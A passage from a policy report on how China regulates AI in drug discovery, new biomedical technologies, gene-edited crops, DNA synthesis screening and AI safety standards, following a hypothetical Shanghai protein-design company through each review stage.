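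That guidance may come soon. Yicai's *国家药监局：积极促进人工智能赋能医药产业创新发展* (2026) reported that NMPA officials met on 19 October 2026 to discuss setting rules for AI in the industry and involving reviewers at "the source of innovation". On 1 December, Yicai Global's *China Proposes Dedicated List of Key Innovative Drug Projects to Hasten Development* described a proposal to give developers of selected early-stage drugs closer contact with reviewers. Both steps would let officials see a company's work earlier, but they are meant to speed up drug development, and neither report mentions checks on design models.

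US and European regulators have set a similar scope. The FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* (2026), agreed with the European regulator, cover AI that generates or analyses evidence in laboratory and animal studies, clinical trials, manufacturing and monitoring after sale, but do not list drug discovery. Zhang Hua, Li and Fu (2026), in *FDA与EMA联合发布《人用药品和生物制品研发中人工智能良好实践指导原则》解读*, treat the principles as a useful model for a Chinese framework that does not yet exist.

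The number of products approved under these rules is hard to determine. Xinhua's *China's innovative drugs gain wider global reach, signaling growing recognition* (2026) gives the NMPA's count of 59 innovative drugs and 51 innovative devices approved between January and mid-September 2026, but these figures do not show how many involved AI.

### The regulation on new biomedical technologies

Some treatments are hard to turn into a standard product. For example, when a hospital alters a patient's own immune cells and puts them back, every dose is different. For years, hospitals studied such treatments under scattered ministry rules. The State Council's Order 818, a regulation on the clinical research and use of new biomedical technologies, now gives these treatments a separate regulatory route. Premier Li Qiang signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 May 2026.

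The regulation covers medical techniques that act on human cells or molecules, use biological principles and have not yet been in clinical use in China. *细胞与基因治疗 IIT 与商业化迈入新纪元* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) notes that a 2019 draft lacked the last condition, and interprets its addition as a sign that the government wants to encourage innovation. Under Article 55, trials of drugs and devices are governed by drug and device law instead.

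Order 818 does not mention AI. Its conditions concern the people, the hospital and the evidence:

- The organisation that starts the research must be a legal person established in China. It must first show in laboratory and animal studies that the technique is safe and effective.
- The research must take place in a top-grade (tertiary grade A) hospital, under a senior doctor.
- The hospital's academic committee and its ethics committee must both approve the plan.
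- The hospital must then file the study with the health commission within five working days.
- Participants must give written consent, and nobody may charge them for taking part.

Filing is a weaker control than approval because the regulation sets no waiting period and the commission assesses studies after they are on file. The commission may order a pause or changes, and must stop a study that carries major technical or ethical risks. The 2019 draft, *生物医学新技术临床应用管理条例（征求意见稿）*, would have graded research by risk and assigned low- and medium-risk studies to the provinces. Under the final text, every study goes to the national commission but can start on the hospital's own judgement.

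Wider use needs the commission's approval. Experts assess the safety and ethics of the technique, and the commission decides within 15 working days of receiving their opinion, but the regulation sets no deadline for the experts. After approval, hospitals that meet the conditions may offer the treatment and charge for it.

Nobody may study a technique that the law prohibits or that raises major ethical problems. This ban covers implanting edited embryos, as He Jiankui did. The heaviest fines equal those in Article 74 of the Biosecurity Law.

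| Violation | Fine on the organisation | Ban on this kind of research |
|---|---|---|
| Studying or using a prohibited technique | 1 million to 10 million yuan, or 10 to 20 times illegal gains of 1 million or more | 5 years; 10 years to life for those responsible |
| Research without proof from earlier studies or without committee approval; clinical use without state approval | 500,000 to 5 million yuan, or 5 to 10 times illegal gains of 1 million or more | 3 years; 5 years for those responsible |
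| Research by an unqualified organisation or hospital | 200,000 to 1 million yuan | 2 years; 3 years for those responsible |
| Research without written consent, or with forged records | 100,000 to 500,000 yuan | 2 years for those responsible |

A hospital can face a penalty of 5 million yuan for skipping ethics review of a gene therapy, while a company that skips it for an AI model faces only the milder penalties in the scientific progress law.

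Hainan tested a similar approach before the State Council legislated nationally. *重磅生物医学新技术/IIT 新规（818 号令）正式生效* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in a medical tourism zone there, under provincial rules of November 2024, and a Guangdong guide to filing stem cell and other cell studies. Just before the national regulation took effect, the health commission published draft rules on approvals. Caixin's *China Moves to Tighten Oversight of Cutting-Edge Biomedical Therapies* (2026) reported that the rules would close loopholes that let some institutions profit from experimental treatment. The commission issued the final version on 30 April, 11 days after the draft.

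### Choosing between the two routes

An organisation decides for itself whether its treatment is a technology or a drug, using a guideline in the health commission's April 2026 gazette. The guideline comes with a first list of technologies, including gene therapies, altered cells, engineered viruses that attack tumours, organs from gene-edited animals, and brain-computer interfaces. Results from the technology route support only an application for approval as a technology, so a company that wants to sell its treatment as a drug must run separate drug trials.

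Fewer treatments can be approved for wider use than for research. A treatment qualifies for wider use only if it is highly individualized or for a rare disease, and if no drug that works in the same way has gone on sale or started its final trials. For rare-disease treatments, the second condition considers only drugs for the same disease. Medical devices cannot take this route to market.

The choice of route affects AI because some of these treatments depend on a model every time a doctor uses them. In one kind of cancer treatment, scientists sequence a patient's tumour, software picks the fragments most likely to provoke an immune attack, and the hospital injects those fragments or genetic instructions for them. A hospital could file a study of this treatment because the list includes techniques that activate immune cells with antigens. Each patient gets a different product, so reviewers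 cannot judge the treatment by testing just one. They would need to know how well the software chooses fragments, but Order 818 has no equivalent of the device guidance on training data and algorithm changes. If the software works on data from a clinical sequencing machine, reviewers could treat it as a medical device and apply that guidance, but the regulation does not settle whether they should.

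### A shorter route for gene-edited plants

The agriculture ministry has moved faster with gene-edited crops. The developer of a conventional genetically modified crop must complete a pilot trial, a release into the environment and a larger production trial before applying for a safety certificate. In January 2022 the ministry issued a trial guideline for gene-edited plants that contain no foreign genes. If the new trait does not raise environmental or food safety risks, the developer may apply for the certificate straight after the pilot trial, which saves at least two rounds of field trials. The ministry issued the first such certificate in 2023, for a soybean with healthier oil.

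The reasoning is that a small edit may resemble a mutation that could arise naturally or through ordinary breeding, so the plant deserves less suspicion than one carrying a gene from another species. Because the ministry, like the NMPA, judges the result, developers who use AI to choose an edit get the same treatment as those who find it by trial and error. Human gene therapies have no comparable easier route, because a mistake harms a patient directly, whereas a bad crop can usually be withdrawn before many people eat it.

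### The Shanghai company's drug, from design to trial

The Shanghai company wants to sell a protein made in a factory and given to patients, so it takes the drug route. If it instead gave patients the gene for the protein inside tiny fat particles, the treatment would match an item on the technology list, and a hospital could begin a study after committee approval and filing. The company would still need drug trials to sell the treatment as a drug later.

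| Stage | Who looks | What they examine |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model and designing proteins | The ethics committee | The AI, mainly its data and intended use |
| Making proteins and testing them in cells | The company's own scientists | The product |
| Safety studies in animals | A certified laboratory and an animal ethics committee | The product |
| Application for a clinical trial | The NMPA's drug review centre | The product, and any model whose output the company uses as evidence |
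| Clinical trials | Hospital ethics committees and the review centre | The product, the patients' safety and the trial's computer systems |
| Permission to sell | The NMPA | The product and the factory |
| Release of the model's weights | No drug or device regulator | Nothing |

The drug regulator first learns of the project when the company applies for a trial. By then the scientists have discarded most of the several hundred designs, some of which may have killed healthy cells. No rule requires the scientists to report the discarded designs or explain why they dropped them, and the review centre has no reason to ask about them because no patient will receive them.

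If the company also wrote a program that reads patients' scans and recommends who should get the drug, that program would probably be a Class III device. The NMPA would examine the program's training data, who labelled the data, how the program performs on unfamiliar scanners and every significant change to its algorithm. The protein-design model, which can do more harm if someone misuses it, would go through none of these checks.

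### Is product review enough?

Product review works well for patients. Researchers have long found drugs by luck, by screening thousands of chemicals or by copying natural substances, and regulators have never needed to understand the method to judge whether a drug was safe. A protein that damages the liver will do so whether a chemist or a model proposed it, and animal studies and trials are meant to catch it. Checking the discovery model as well would take time, and reviewers would learn little about the drug, because a good model can propose a bad protein. The NMPA would also have to recruit experts in a technology that changes every few months. UDN quotes an estimate that AI drug discovery is only about 6% of the market, so an early rule might also lock in the wrong requirements.

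This argument depends on the trials being as thorough as before. If companies start to replace some animal studies with a model's prediction that a protein is not toxic, the model becomes part of the safety evidence, and reviewers have to examine it. The existing guidance on models in drug development gives them a basis for this, and the promised guidance on AI could make it explicit. When software designs a new treatment for each patient, the product is hard to separate from the model, and the device rules on algorithm changes would be a sensible starting point for regulating such treatments.

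Product review is much less effective against misuse. A drug regulator assesses whether a substance is safe for the people who will take it, not what else the company's model could design or who else can use the model. The most dangerous outputs, such as toxins, would never appear in an application because nobody would seek approval to sell them.

This does not mean the NMPA should review design tools. Its staff know about patients and factories, and a company could design a protein for a detergent or a crop without dealing with the agency. A biosecurity check on the model would have to come from a body that covers all of biology, or happen at a step that every design must pass through to be physically made. For the Shanghai company, and for most laboratories that do not make their own DNA, that step is ordering DNA from a supplier.

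## Codes of conduct and the screening of DNA orders

Chinese law does not require a company that makes DNA to check the order or the customer. Voluntary codes of conduct for scientists and voluntary checks by some suppliers partly fill this gap. Tianjin University's Center for Biosafety Research and Strategy helped write China's best-known biosecurity code in 2021 and later surveyed the country's DNA synthesis industry.

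### The Tianjin Guidelines

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its member states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. In 2006 the members agreed to encourage codes of conduct to make scientists more aware of misuse. China and Pakistan submitted a model code written by scholars at the Tianjin centre in 2016, and a follow-up in 2018.

The text gained wider backing after foreign partners helped rewrite it. From January 2021 the Tianjin centre worked with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States and the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a global network of science academies. According to IAP, the partners consulted about 20 international experts at two online workshops and kept in close contact with the US State Department and the Chinese foreign ministry. IAP endorsed the revised text in July 2021 under the title Tianjin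 Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists.

The Guidelines are material for universities, companies and governments to draw on in their own codes. They have no penalties and no system for checking compliance. China and Pakistan's *The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (2022), a working paper for the Convention's members, contains the full text. The ten principles cover ethics, law, responsible conduct, research participants, the management of research, training, publication, public engagement, the role of institutions and international cooperation. The term "scientists" includes people who fund, plan, manage or oversee research, so the Guidelines cover a biotechnology company's managers as well as its laboratory staff.

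The Guidelines mention neither AI nor DNA synthesis, but some of the principles fit the Shanghai company's project. Scientists should consider biosecurity at every stage of research, which would include the months when the proteins exist only as files. When they publish, they should weigh the benefits against the possible harm. A company that applied this principle to its model weights would have to consider how strangers might use them. The 2026 measures on AI ethics review do not require this.

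There is little evidence that the Guidelines have changed what scientists do. China's foreign ministry says in *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) that the World Health Organization included them in its framework for responsible use of the life sciences, but this shows influence on another guidance document, not on laboratories. In their working paper, China and Pakistan proposed that the Convention's members share their experience of spreading the Guidelines and report on it to the next review conference. That might have produced some evidence, but the members have not even agreed how to refer to the Guidelines.

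### China at the Biological Weapons Convention

China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, introduced the Guidelines to the Convention's experts in September 2021, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Pakistan Press BWC on New Guidelines*. China and Pakistan, later joined by Brazil, wanted the 2022 review conference to endorse them. The United States supported endorsement at the time, and the Chinese foreign ministry told reporters that the Guidelines had received wide support (CGTN, 2022). The question nevertheless went to a working group that the conference set up to strengthen the Convention.

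CBW Events, which publishes daily reports on the Convention's meetings, recorded that by 2025 the United States would no longer accept a paragraph endorsing the Guidelines without mentioning any others, and attributed the shift to political change in the United States. In August 2026 the American delegation proposed deleting the reference to the Guidelines. Iran suggested that the group "take note" of them. China replied that earlier drafts had used "endorse" and that it would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge", according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

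The members also disagree about verification. The Convention has no inspectors and no formal way to check whether states comply. Negotiations on a binding protocol began in the 1990s and stopped in 2001. China's foreign ministry says it regrets that they stopped and calls a verification mechanism the most effective way to ensure compliance. China has submitted a working paper asking the group to prepare for new negotiations on such a mechanism. At the group's August 2026 session, the United States questioned the term "legally-binding" in the text on verification. By the end of the session, the members had settled most of the topics that future talks might cover, but not whether the outcome could be binding. The group's last session was due on 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027.

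Verification would mainly help against a government with a secret weapons programme, and would do little about an individual who orders dangerous DNA from a company, which is the risk that screening addresses. China can therefore press for verification in Geneva without contradicting its lack of rules for DNA suppliers at home, though it could regulate those suppliers without any other country's agreement.

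### How a supplier screens an order

A laboratory that needs a particular piece of DNA usually sends the sequence to a supplier, which makes the molecule and ships it. Wang, Sun and Zhang (2025), in *Mechanisms and applications of gene synthesis screening*, describe the American model of screening, which the main industry group also follows:

1. **Sequence check.** Software compares the ordered sequence, and the protein it would produce, with a database of sequences of concern. Most of these come from microbes and toxins that governments already control.
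2. **Customer check.** If the software finds a match, the supplier asks who the customer is and what the DNA is for. The customer can show a business licence, published research, the name of a biosafety officer or internal approval documents.
3. **Decision.** If the answers resolve the concern, the supplier fills the order. Otherwise it holds the order and reports it to the authorities.
4. **Record.** The supplier keeps details of the order. American guidance from 2023 asks for records of transfers for at least three years.

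The idea of screening DNA orders dates from 2006, when an American government advisory board pointed out a weakness in lists of dangerous organisms. Such lists rely on an organism's classification to show what it can do, but someone with synthetic DNA can make an unlisted sequence that works like a listed one. Specialists later identified the order as the most practical point for a check, because raw materials, sequence information, equipment and know-how come together there.

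Companies acted before governments did. In 2008 an association of American and German firms adopted a standard that relied on trained staff to examine orders, while two other companies built a cheaper system that automatically compared orders with a list. Wang and colleagues think that human reviewers were better at spotting new threats. In 2009 several suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which now has about 40 members and a common screening protocol.

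The United States issued its first guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010. In 2023 it extended the guidance from double-stranded DNA to all DNA and RNA, and addressed it to customers and makers of synthesis machines as well as suppliers. A 2024 framework gave suppliers an incentive to comply, because researchers with federal funding should buy only from suppliers that follow it. An executive order of May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace that framework. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a web page of the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), lists the new version as still to come.

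### What screening can miss

Screening software can miss new designs that resemble nothing in its database, as well as known dangers that the database leaves out. Widening the database catches more, but it also flags more harmless genes from dangerous organisms. Staff must then review each alert, which costs money and delays honest customers. Suppliers also cannot normally see what a customer has ordered elsewhere. Wang and colleagues conclude that screening has to work alongside other controls.

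Deciding who is a legitimate customer is difficult because countries have no agreed standard. Under the American guidance, suppliers should check customers against the US government's trade restriction lists. Suppliers that use a screening platform built on this guidance therefore enforce American export law, even in China. Orders may also reveal a laboratory's unpublished work, and Wang and colleagues say it is unclear whether this information counts as "important data" under Chinese data law. For these reasons, they want China to build its own database, software and platform. They also want it to help write international standards.

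Suppliers can at least test their screening software. Since August 2025 NIST, the American standards agency, has worked through three partner organisations to provide a monthly set of 1,000 test sequences, including 200 that the software should flag and 200 that it should not. Suppliers return their answers for scoring, and NIST receives the results without the companies' names. A regulator could use a similar test to check whether a supplier's screening works, instead of relying on the supplier's word.

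### Screening in China

Wang and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no national law expressly required suppliers or machine makers to check customers and orders. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, reported in 2026 that China had no mandatory national screening regime. China does not seem to have published a draft rule or standard on screening by late 2026.

Two large Chinese suppliers, BGI and GenScript, belong to the industry consortium, which BGI joined in 2017. Members commit to checking both sequences and customers, but the consortium depends on their fees and goodwill. It can neither require other companies to screen orders nor punish those that do not.

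Tianjin University's survey, which ended in March 2025, gives the best public picture of practice in the rest of the industry. Zhang Weiwen, one of the authors of the Tianjin review, summarised it in *Governance of Dual-Use Risks of Synthetic Biology* (2025), a presentation to the Asia Centre for Health Security. He reported that:

- companies use different software and apply different standards for which sequences to check
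- they keep their own databases, and some update them only once a year
- screening does not happen in real time, although making the DNA typically takes about a day
- staff often lack the expertise to judge an alert and rely too much on who the customer is
- companies hold international orders to higher standards than domestic ones
- practice on storing records and samples varies

The gap between domestic and international orders suggests that foreign rules and customers influence Chinese suppliers more than domestic policy does. Wang and colleagues expect more suppliers, including multinationals operating in China, to declare that they follow the American framework to win federally funded business. Suppliers that sell only within China don't have this incentive.

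It is hard to tell how much of the world's synthetic DNA comes from China. ChinaTalk puts China at about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, without giving a source or defining a provider. The number apparently counts companies, so a small workshop would count the same as GenScript. Zhang Weiwen's figures for 2023 put the Chinese market at 0.9 billion yuan out of a global 7.16 billion, or about 13%. The two figures are compatible if China has many small suppliers or low prices. The market figure may also measure spending by customers in China, which would exclude Chinese companies' exports. China's share of providers matters for how many companies a regulator would have to supervise, but its share of sales is a better guide to how much DNA they make.

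### What the Shanghai company's supplier must do

The Shanghai company sends its supplier the DNA sequences for its most promising proteins. No Chinese rule requires the supplier to compare the sequences with a database, ask what they are for or keep a record for biosecurity purposes. The supplier, like everyone else, is banned from helping anyone develop biological weapons. If it shipped the DNA abroad, it would also have to consider export controls.

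A member of the consortium would also run the sequences through its screening software. Most would probably raise no alert, because newly designed proteins resemble little in the database. A sequence might raise one if, for example, the company had used part of a bacterial toxin to kill tumour cells. The supplier would then ask the company for an explanation.

The company's ethics approval would be useful evidence at that point, since it describes the project and its risks. But the supplier could not easily confirm that it was genuine, because most projects do not appear on the national ethics platform. A supplier with lower standards might accept the order because the customer is an established company in Zhangjiang. It would probably be right about this customer, but the same practice would also let through an order from someone misusing an employee's account.

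### The case for a mandate

AI has made the argument for compulsory screening more urgent, because DNA suppliers are one of the few points through which many dangerous designs must pass. Their checks still work if the designer used an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that in June 2026 scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record keeping in the United States. ChinaTalk lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the supporters.

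Voluntary screening also puts careful companies at a disadvantage. A summary of Beal and Alexanian's *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2025) describes this as a collective action problem, because suppliers that screen spend time and money, while rivals that don't can charge less and deliver faster. A mandate would remove that advantage and make it harder for someone refused by one supplier to find another that doesn't screen.

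ChinaTalk gives reasons for China in particular to act. Chinese developers release many of their models as open weights, which makes controls on the models harder to maintain. The government also already checks the identity of most of its population, which could make customer checks cheaper. This second reason is weaker than it appears, because knowing a customer's name does not show whether the customer has a good reason to order a toxin gene, and the Tianjin survey found that suppliers already rely too much on identity.

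The Chinese government could base a screening requirement on existing law. Wang and colleagues argue that screening would help organisations meet their duty under the Biosecurity Law to identify and respond to risks, and would support the law's system for tracing controlled equipment and agents. ChinaTalk cites Article 63, but that article gives monitoring duties to officials, not suppliers. A supplier might also use the narrow reading of "biotechnology research" to argue that the law does not cover its work, since a strand of DNA is not alive. A State Council regulation that expressly required screening would avoid this dispute.

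### Objections and replies

The Chinese companies in Zhang Weiwen's survey have very low profit margins and worry about the economic effect of a screening mandate. Supporters reply that the cost is modest and that several organisations offer free screening software, including the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Swiss non-profit. In *Competitive Compliance*, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) cite an estimate for the United Kingdom that every £1 spent on screening brings about £3.50 in security benefits, and they expect a similar result in the United States.

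That estimate supports screening as public policy, but it does not answer the companies' objection, because suppliers pay for screening that mostly benefits the public. The estimate also assumes how often screening would prevent a disaster, which nobody knows with any confidence. Free software covers only the sequence check, and expert staff to review alerts and customers are the larger expense. The government could reduce this cost by funding a national team to which small suppliers could refer difficult orders.

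Large companies can spread the cost of compliance over many orders, so a screening mandate might drive out smaller competitors. ChinaTalk replies that firms with about 80% of global synthesis capacity already screen voluntarily, which suggests that screening is affordable. But those firms are mostly large, so the figure is weak evidence that a small Chinese supplier could afford it. Hovde and colleagues argue that uniform standards protect competition instead of helping incumbents. This is more plausible if the mandate sets a simple minimum and provides the tools to meet it.

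Screening a single DNA order adds little delay to drug development, because ordering DNA already takes days and developing a drug takes years. The delay would matter more for an automated laboratory that designs, orders and tests proteins in repeated rounds, because it would recur in every round. Faster software would speed up routine orders, so that only orders that raise an alert would wait for human review.

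**Desktop machines.** A laboratory with its own synthesis machine does not need to order DNA from a supplier. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI 2023) found that central suppliers still produced nearly all synthetic DNA, but it urged governments to act before desktop machines spread. ChinaTalk considers the machines' current abilities limited. The American guidance asks manufacturers to verify customers before selling them machines that can make sequences of concern. China could set a similar rule by putting the machines on the control list under Article 39 of the Biosecurity Law.

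A customer could avoid a screening mandate by ordering from a country without one. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) notes that many suppliers, especially in poorer countries, have no explicit duty to screen. This limits what any one country can achieve, including the United States, where a bill to make screening compulsory is still before the Senate. If China and the United States each wait for the other to act, the gap will remain in two of the largest markets.

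The objections are more about how to design a mandate than whether to have one. A mandate that required every supplier to pass a standard test, check customers when an order raises an alert, and keep records would improve on the practices the Tianjin survey found.

### Proposals made with foreign partners

Chinese organisations have supported compulsory screening in statements drafted with foreigners. In November 2025 American and Chinese experts met in Beijing for a "Track II" dialogue, in which participants do not represent their governments. The dialogue produced the *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity*. Dai Huaicheng, secretary-general of the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA), signed it for the association.

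The statement makes seven recommendations to the international community. One is to "pursue mandatory nucleic acid synthesis and customer screening requirements", in line with each country's laws and practices. Others include joint work on assessing risks from AI and biology, technical safeguards for AI tools, and standards for overseeing dual-use research. The two organisations also agree that nobody should create mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, and want national and international rules on it.

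The statement focuses on preventing misuse by people and groups outside government. It does not address how to check what states are doing, a question that has divided the Convention's members for decades. That probably made agreement easier. The wording on domestic laws also lets China adopt its own screening system, as the Tianjin scholars want, without accepting American lists.

INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (December 2025) goes into more detail on AI. INHR is a non-profit with offices in Geneva and the United States, and the recommendations came out of a dialogue among American, Chinese and other experts. The Chinese endorsers are the Tianjin centre, Concordia AI, the Horizon Insights Center and a photosynthesis laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Their support shows interest among Chinese specialists, but none can commit the government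 or the Academy as a whole.

The endorsers recommend screening policies that cover DNA suppliers, their customers and makers of desktop machines. They also want governments to study when to restrict open release of AI models that could lead to global disasters. They suggest considering limits on access to the weights of some models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. They propose that developers of biological models assess biosecurity risks before development begins. If China adopted these ideas, someone would have to consider what else the Shanghai company's model might design, both before the company trained it and before it released the weights.

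### The US-China dialogue

China and the United States now have official channels through which they could discuss screening. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 a dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). It is not clear whether either the dialogue or the incident channel will cover biology.

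Before the summit, ChinaTalk had urged the governments to put DNA screening on the agenda. It argued that in arms control, a country that keeps its promise can end up weaker if the other cheats, so each wants proof before it acts. It said screening carries much less of this risk, because each country benefits from stopping dangerous orders at home whatever the other does. In its view, each could regulate its own suppliers and publish evidence of progress without a treaty or inspections.

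ChinaTalk advises against taking the subject to the Biological Weapons Convention, where disputes about verification and sovereignty could delay it. The argument over a single verb in the text on the Tianjin Guidelines supports that advice. The newsletter also claims that such disputes have pushed both China and the United States away from verification. That is hard to reconcile with China's stated support for a verification mechanism, although China could support one in principle and still be reluctant to accept inspectors.

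The governments would also need to agree on how to measure progress. They could report the share of suppliers that pass an independent test or the share of orders that suppliers screen. Suppliers are easier to count, but a large number of small companies can distort the figure. The share of orders is a more direct measure of how much DNA goes unchecked, but companies are reluctant to disclose order data. The choice matters especially for China if it has about a third of the world's suppliers but a much smaller share of the market.

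## The AI Safety Governance Framework and its three versions

A DNA supplier sees a design only after a model has produced it. Rules on the models come mainly from the CAC, which regulates online services, and from TC260, the standards committee that works under its guidance. The CAC's rules are binding but contain almost nothing on biology. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is voluntary and has covered biological weapons since its first version in 2024.

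### What the binding rules test for

Since March 2022, companies have had to file a recommendation algorithm with the CAC if their service could shape public opinion or mobilise the public. They describe the service, the type of algorithm and their own assessment of its safety. Under the 2023 generative AI measures, providers of public chatbots, image generators and similar services that meet the same test must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms.

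The measures ban content that endangers national security, promotes terrorism or breaks other laws. Instructions for making a biological weapon would clearly qualify, but the assessment does not specifically check for them. Companies follow the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, which lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content contrary to "core socialist values", including incitement to subversion, terrorism and pornography
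- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial wrongs, such as infringing intellectual property
- seven violations of personal rights, such as privacy and reputation
- two failures of accuracy or reliability in sensitive services, such as medical advice

The company tests its model with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The bank must include at least 50 questions on each of the first 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the others. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of harmless ones.

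None of the 31 risks is about pathogens, toxins or weapons. A company could include questions about them under terrorism or national security, but its model could pass without being tested on any. The item on medical advice covers wrong answers, but the danger in biosecurity is that someone could misuse a correct one. A 2024 technical document that preceded the standard told companies to watch for the use of generative AI to make biological or chemical weapons, but set no test for this.

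Biological design tools mostly fall outside the filing system for generative AI. A website that generates protein sequences for the public might count as a generative AI service, because the measures cover text, images, audio, video "and other content". But the duty to file depends on influence over public opinion, which a protein model does not have, so a model that can redesign a virus is less likely to need filing than a chatbot that recommends films.

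### How the framework developed

TC260 published version 1.0 on 9 September 2024, version 2.0 on 15 September 2025 and version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, each during China's annual cybersecurity week. All three have official English translations. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the CAC's data and technology centre and the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies among the bodies that compiled version 3.0. OhmyNews counts 26 such bodies, including universities and companies.

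Each version describes risks, pairs them with technical countermeasures and adds broader policy measures. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by SESEC, a European office that tracks Chinese standards, explains how the second version changed the first.

| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of risk | Flaws in the technology, and risks from its use | Adds wider effects on society and the environment | Keeps the three types |
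| Grading | Calls for AI systems to be graded | Five grades of risk, based on three factors | Keeps the three factors |
| Open-weight models | No separate discussion of their risks | Flaws spread to other models; criminals can train harmful ones | Users can remove safeguards; developers cannot repair every copy |
| Advice organised by | Type of organisation or user | Stage of the AI's life | Stage of the AI's life, with an appendix on agents |

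Commentators tend to describe the latest version as the practical one. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compared version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual. A year later, OhmyNews compared version 2.0 to a map legend and version 3.0 to a manual. Each new version has given more detailed advice, but companies can still choose whether to follow it.

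### Biological weapons in the three texts

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) treats biological weapons as a misuse of dual-use technology. It warns that AI could greatly lower the skill "non-experts" need to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It proposes that developers keep sensitive data about such weapons out of training, limit each system to its intended uses, and get better at tracing what people end up using it for.

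Version 2.0 shifts attention from amateurs to organised groups. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), by two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, quotes its warning of a "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" related to these weapons. According to the paper, Version 2.0 says that extremist groups and terrorists might acquire the knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents while it answers. Sheehan and Singer consider this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern AI models inevitably take in dual-use knowledge during training.

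Version 2.0 still tells developers to exclude sensitive weapons data from training, but this does little about the retrieval risk it describes. A chatbot that can search the internet or a user's own files can find a paper that its developer left out of the training data, so the developer would also have to control what the model retrieves and how it answers.

Data exclusion suits biological design tools better, since most learn from sequences and structures and do not search for documents. A developer could leave out the genomes of viruses that infect people, for example. But excluding data on toxins may make a model worse at predicting whether a new drug is toxic, or at designing toxin-based drugs that kill tumour cells. TC260 does not seem to have published a list of which biological data are sensitive, so developers would have to weigh safety against usefulness themselves.

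Neither version distinguishes chatbots that explain known methods from design tools that propose new proteins, although the word "capabilities" in version 2.0 is broad enough to cover both.

Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology quoted by Sheehan and Singer, sees the treatment of extreme risks, such as AI-made weapons of mass destruction, as one of the most important updates in version 2.0. Version 1.0 had already mentioned both weapons and loss of control over AI, so the main change was that version 2.0 gave them more space and explanation.

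In 2026, TC260 focused mostly on risks outside biology. The preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes automated cyberattacks, online risks that spread to the physical world, and models that improve themselves, but does not mention biology. The principles that follow call for research into shared rules on "catastrophic risks" from AI, without listing them. OhmyNews reads version 3.0 as including all the disaster risks in the American debate, along with Chinese concerns such as ideological security and foreign export controls.

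### Open-weight models

Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models, and the government has generally supported this. According to Sheehan and Singer, version 2.0 was the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of open models. It warned that defects in an open base model could pass to the models others build on it, and that criminals would find it easier to train "malicious models". In response, it called for better assessment of how defects spread. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying, with good reason, since assessing defects does not stop anyone from misusing a model that works as intended.

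Version 3.0 describes the problem with open-weight models more precisely, stating that users may remove, weaken or bypass their safety mechanisms and that developers cannot update every copy. This means that even if a developer withheld virus data when training a biological model, someone else could later train the published model on those data.

In the same paragraph, TC260 criticises closed models because their makers set the safety rules alone, outsiders find these rules hard to audit, and users cannot adjust them. It treats openness as a trade-off and does not recommend there that the release of any model be restricted. However, the risk differs by field. A university can benefit from inspecting an open chatbot for political bias, but being able to inspect a virus-design model does little to offset the danger of letting anyone run it.

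### What officials said about biology

Version 1.0 discussed ethics in terms of discrimination, changes to the social order and AI that escapes human control. Version 2.0 added research ethics, which Sheehan and Singer link to wider access to biological information in fields such as biology and genetics.

The CAC returned to this subject on 1 September 2026, two weeks before version 3.0 appeared, when Wang Lihong, a deputy head of its cybersecurity coordination bureau, described five security challenges from AI at a press conference. She used biology as an example of one of them, misuse. Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* reports her saying that AI makes it easier for newcomers to start work in biology and genetics, where she sees "high ethical risks". Both that report and Guangming Online's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战*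 (2026) include her warning that this could lead to breaches of research ethics.

Wang thus presented biology as a question of ethics, and did not mention biological weapons in the reported remarks. The distinction affects which officials would respond. The existing ethics committees are the natural bodies to deal with unethical research, though they have little influence over someone who works outside an institution. A weapons threat would also give police, military bodies and export officials reason to act.

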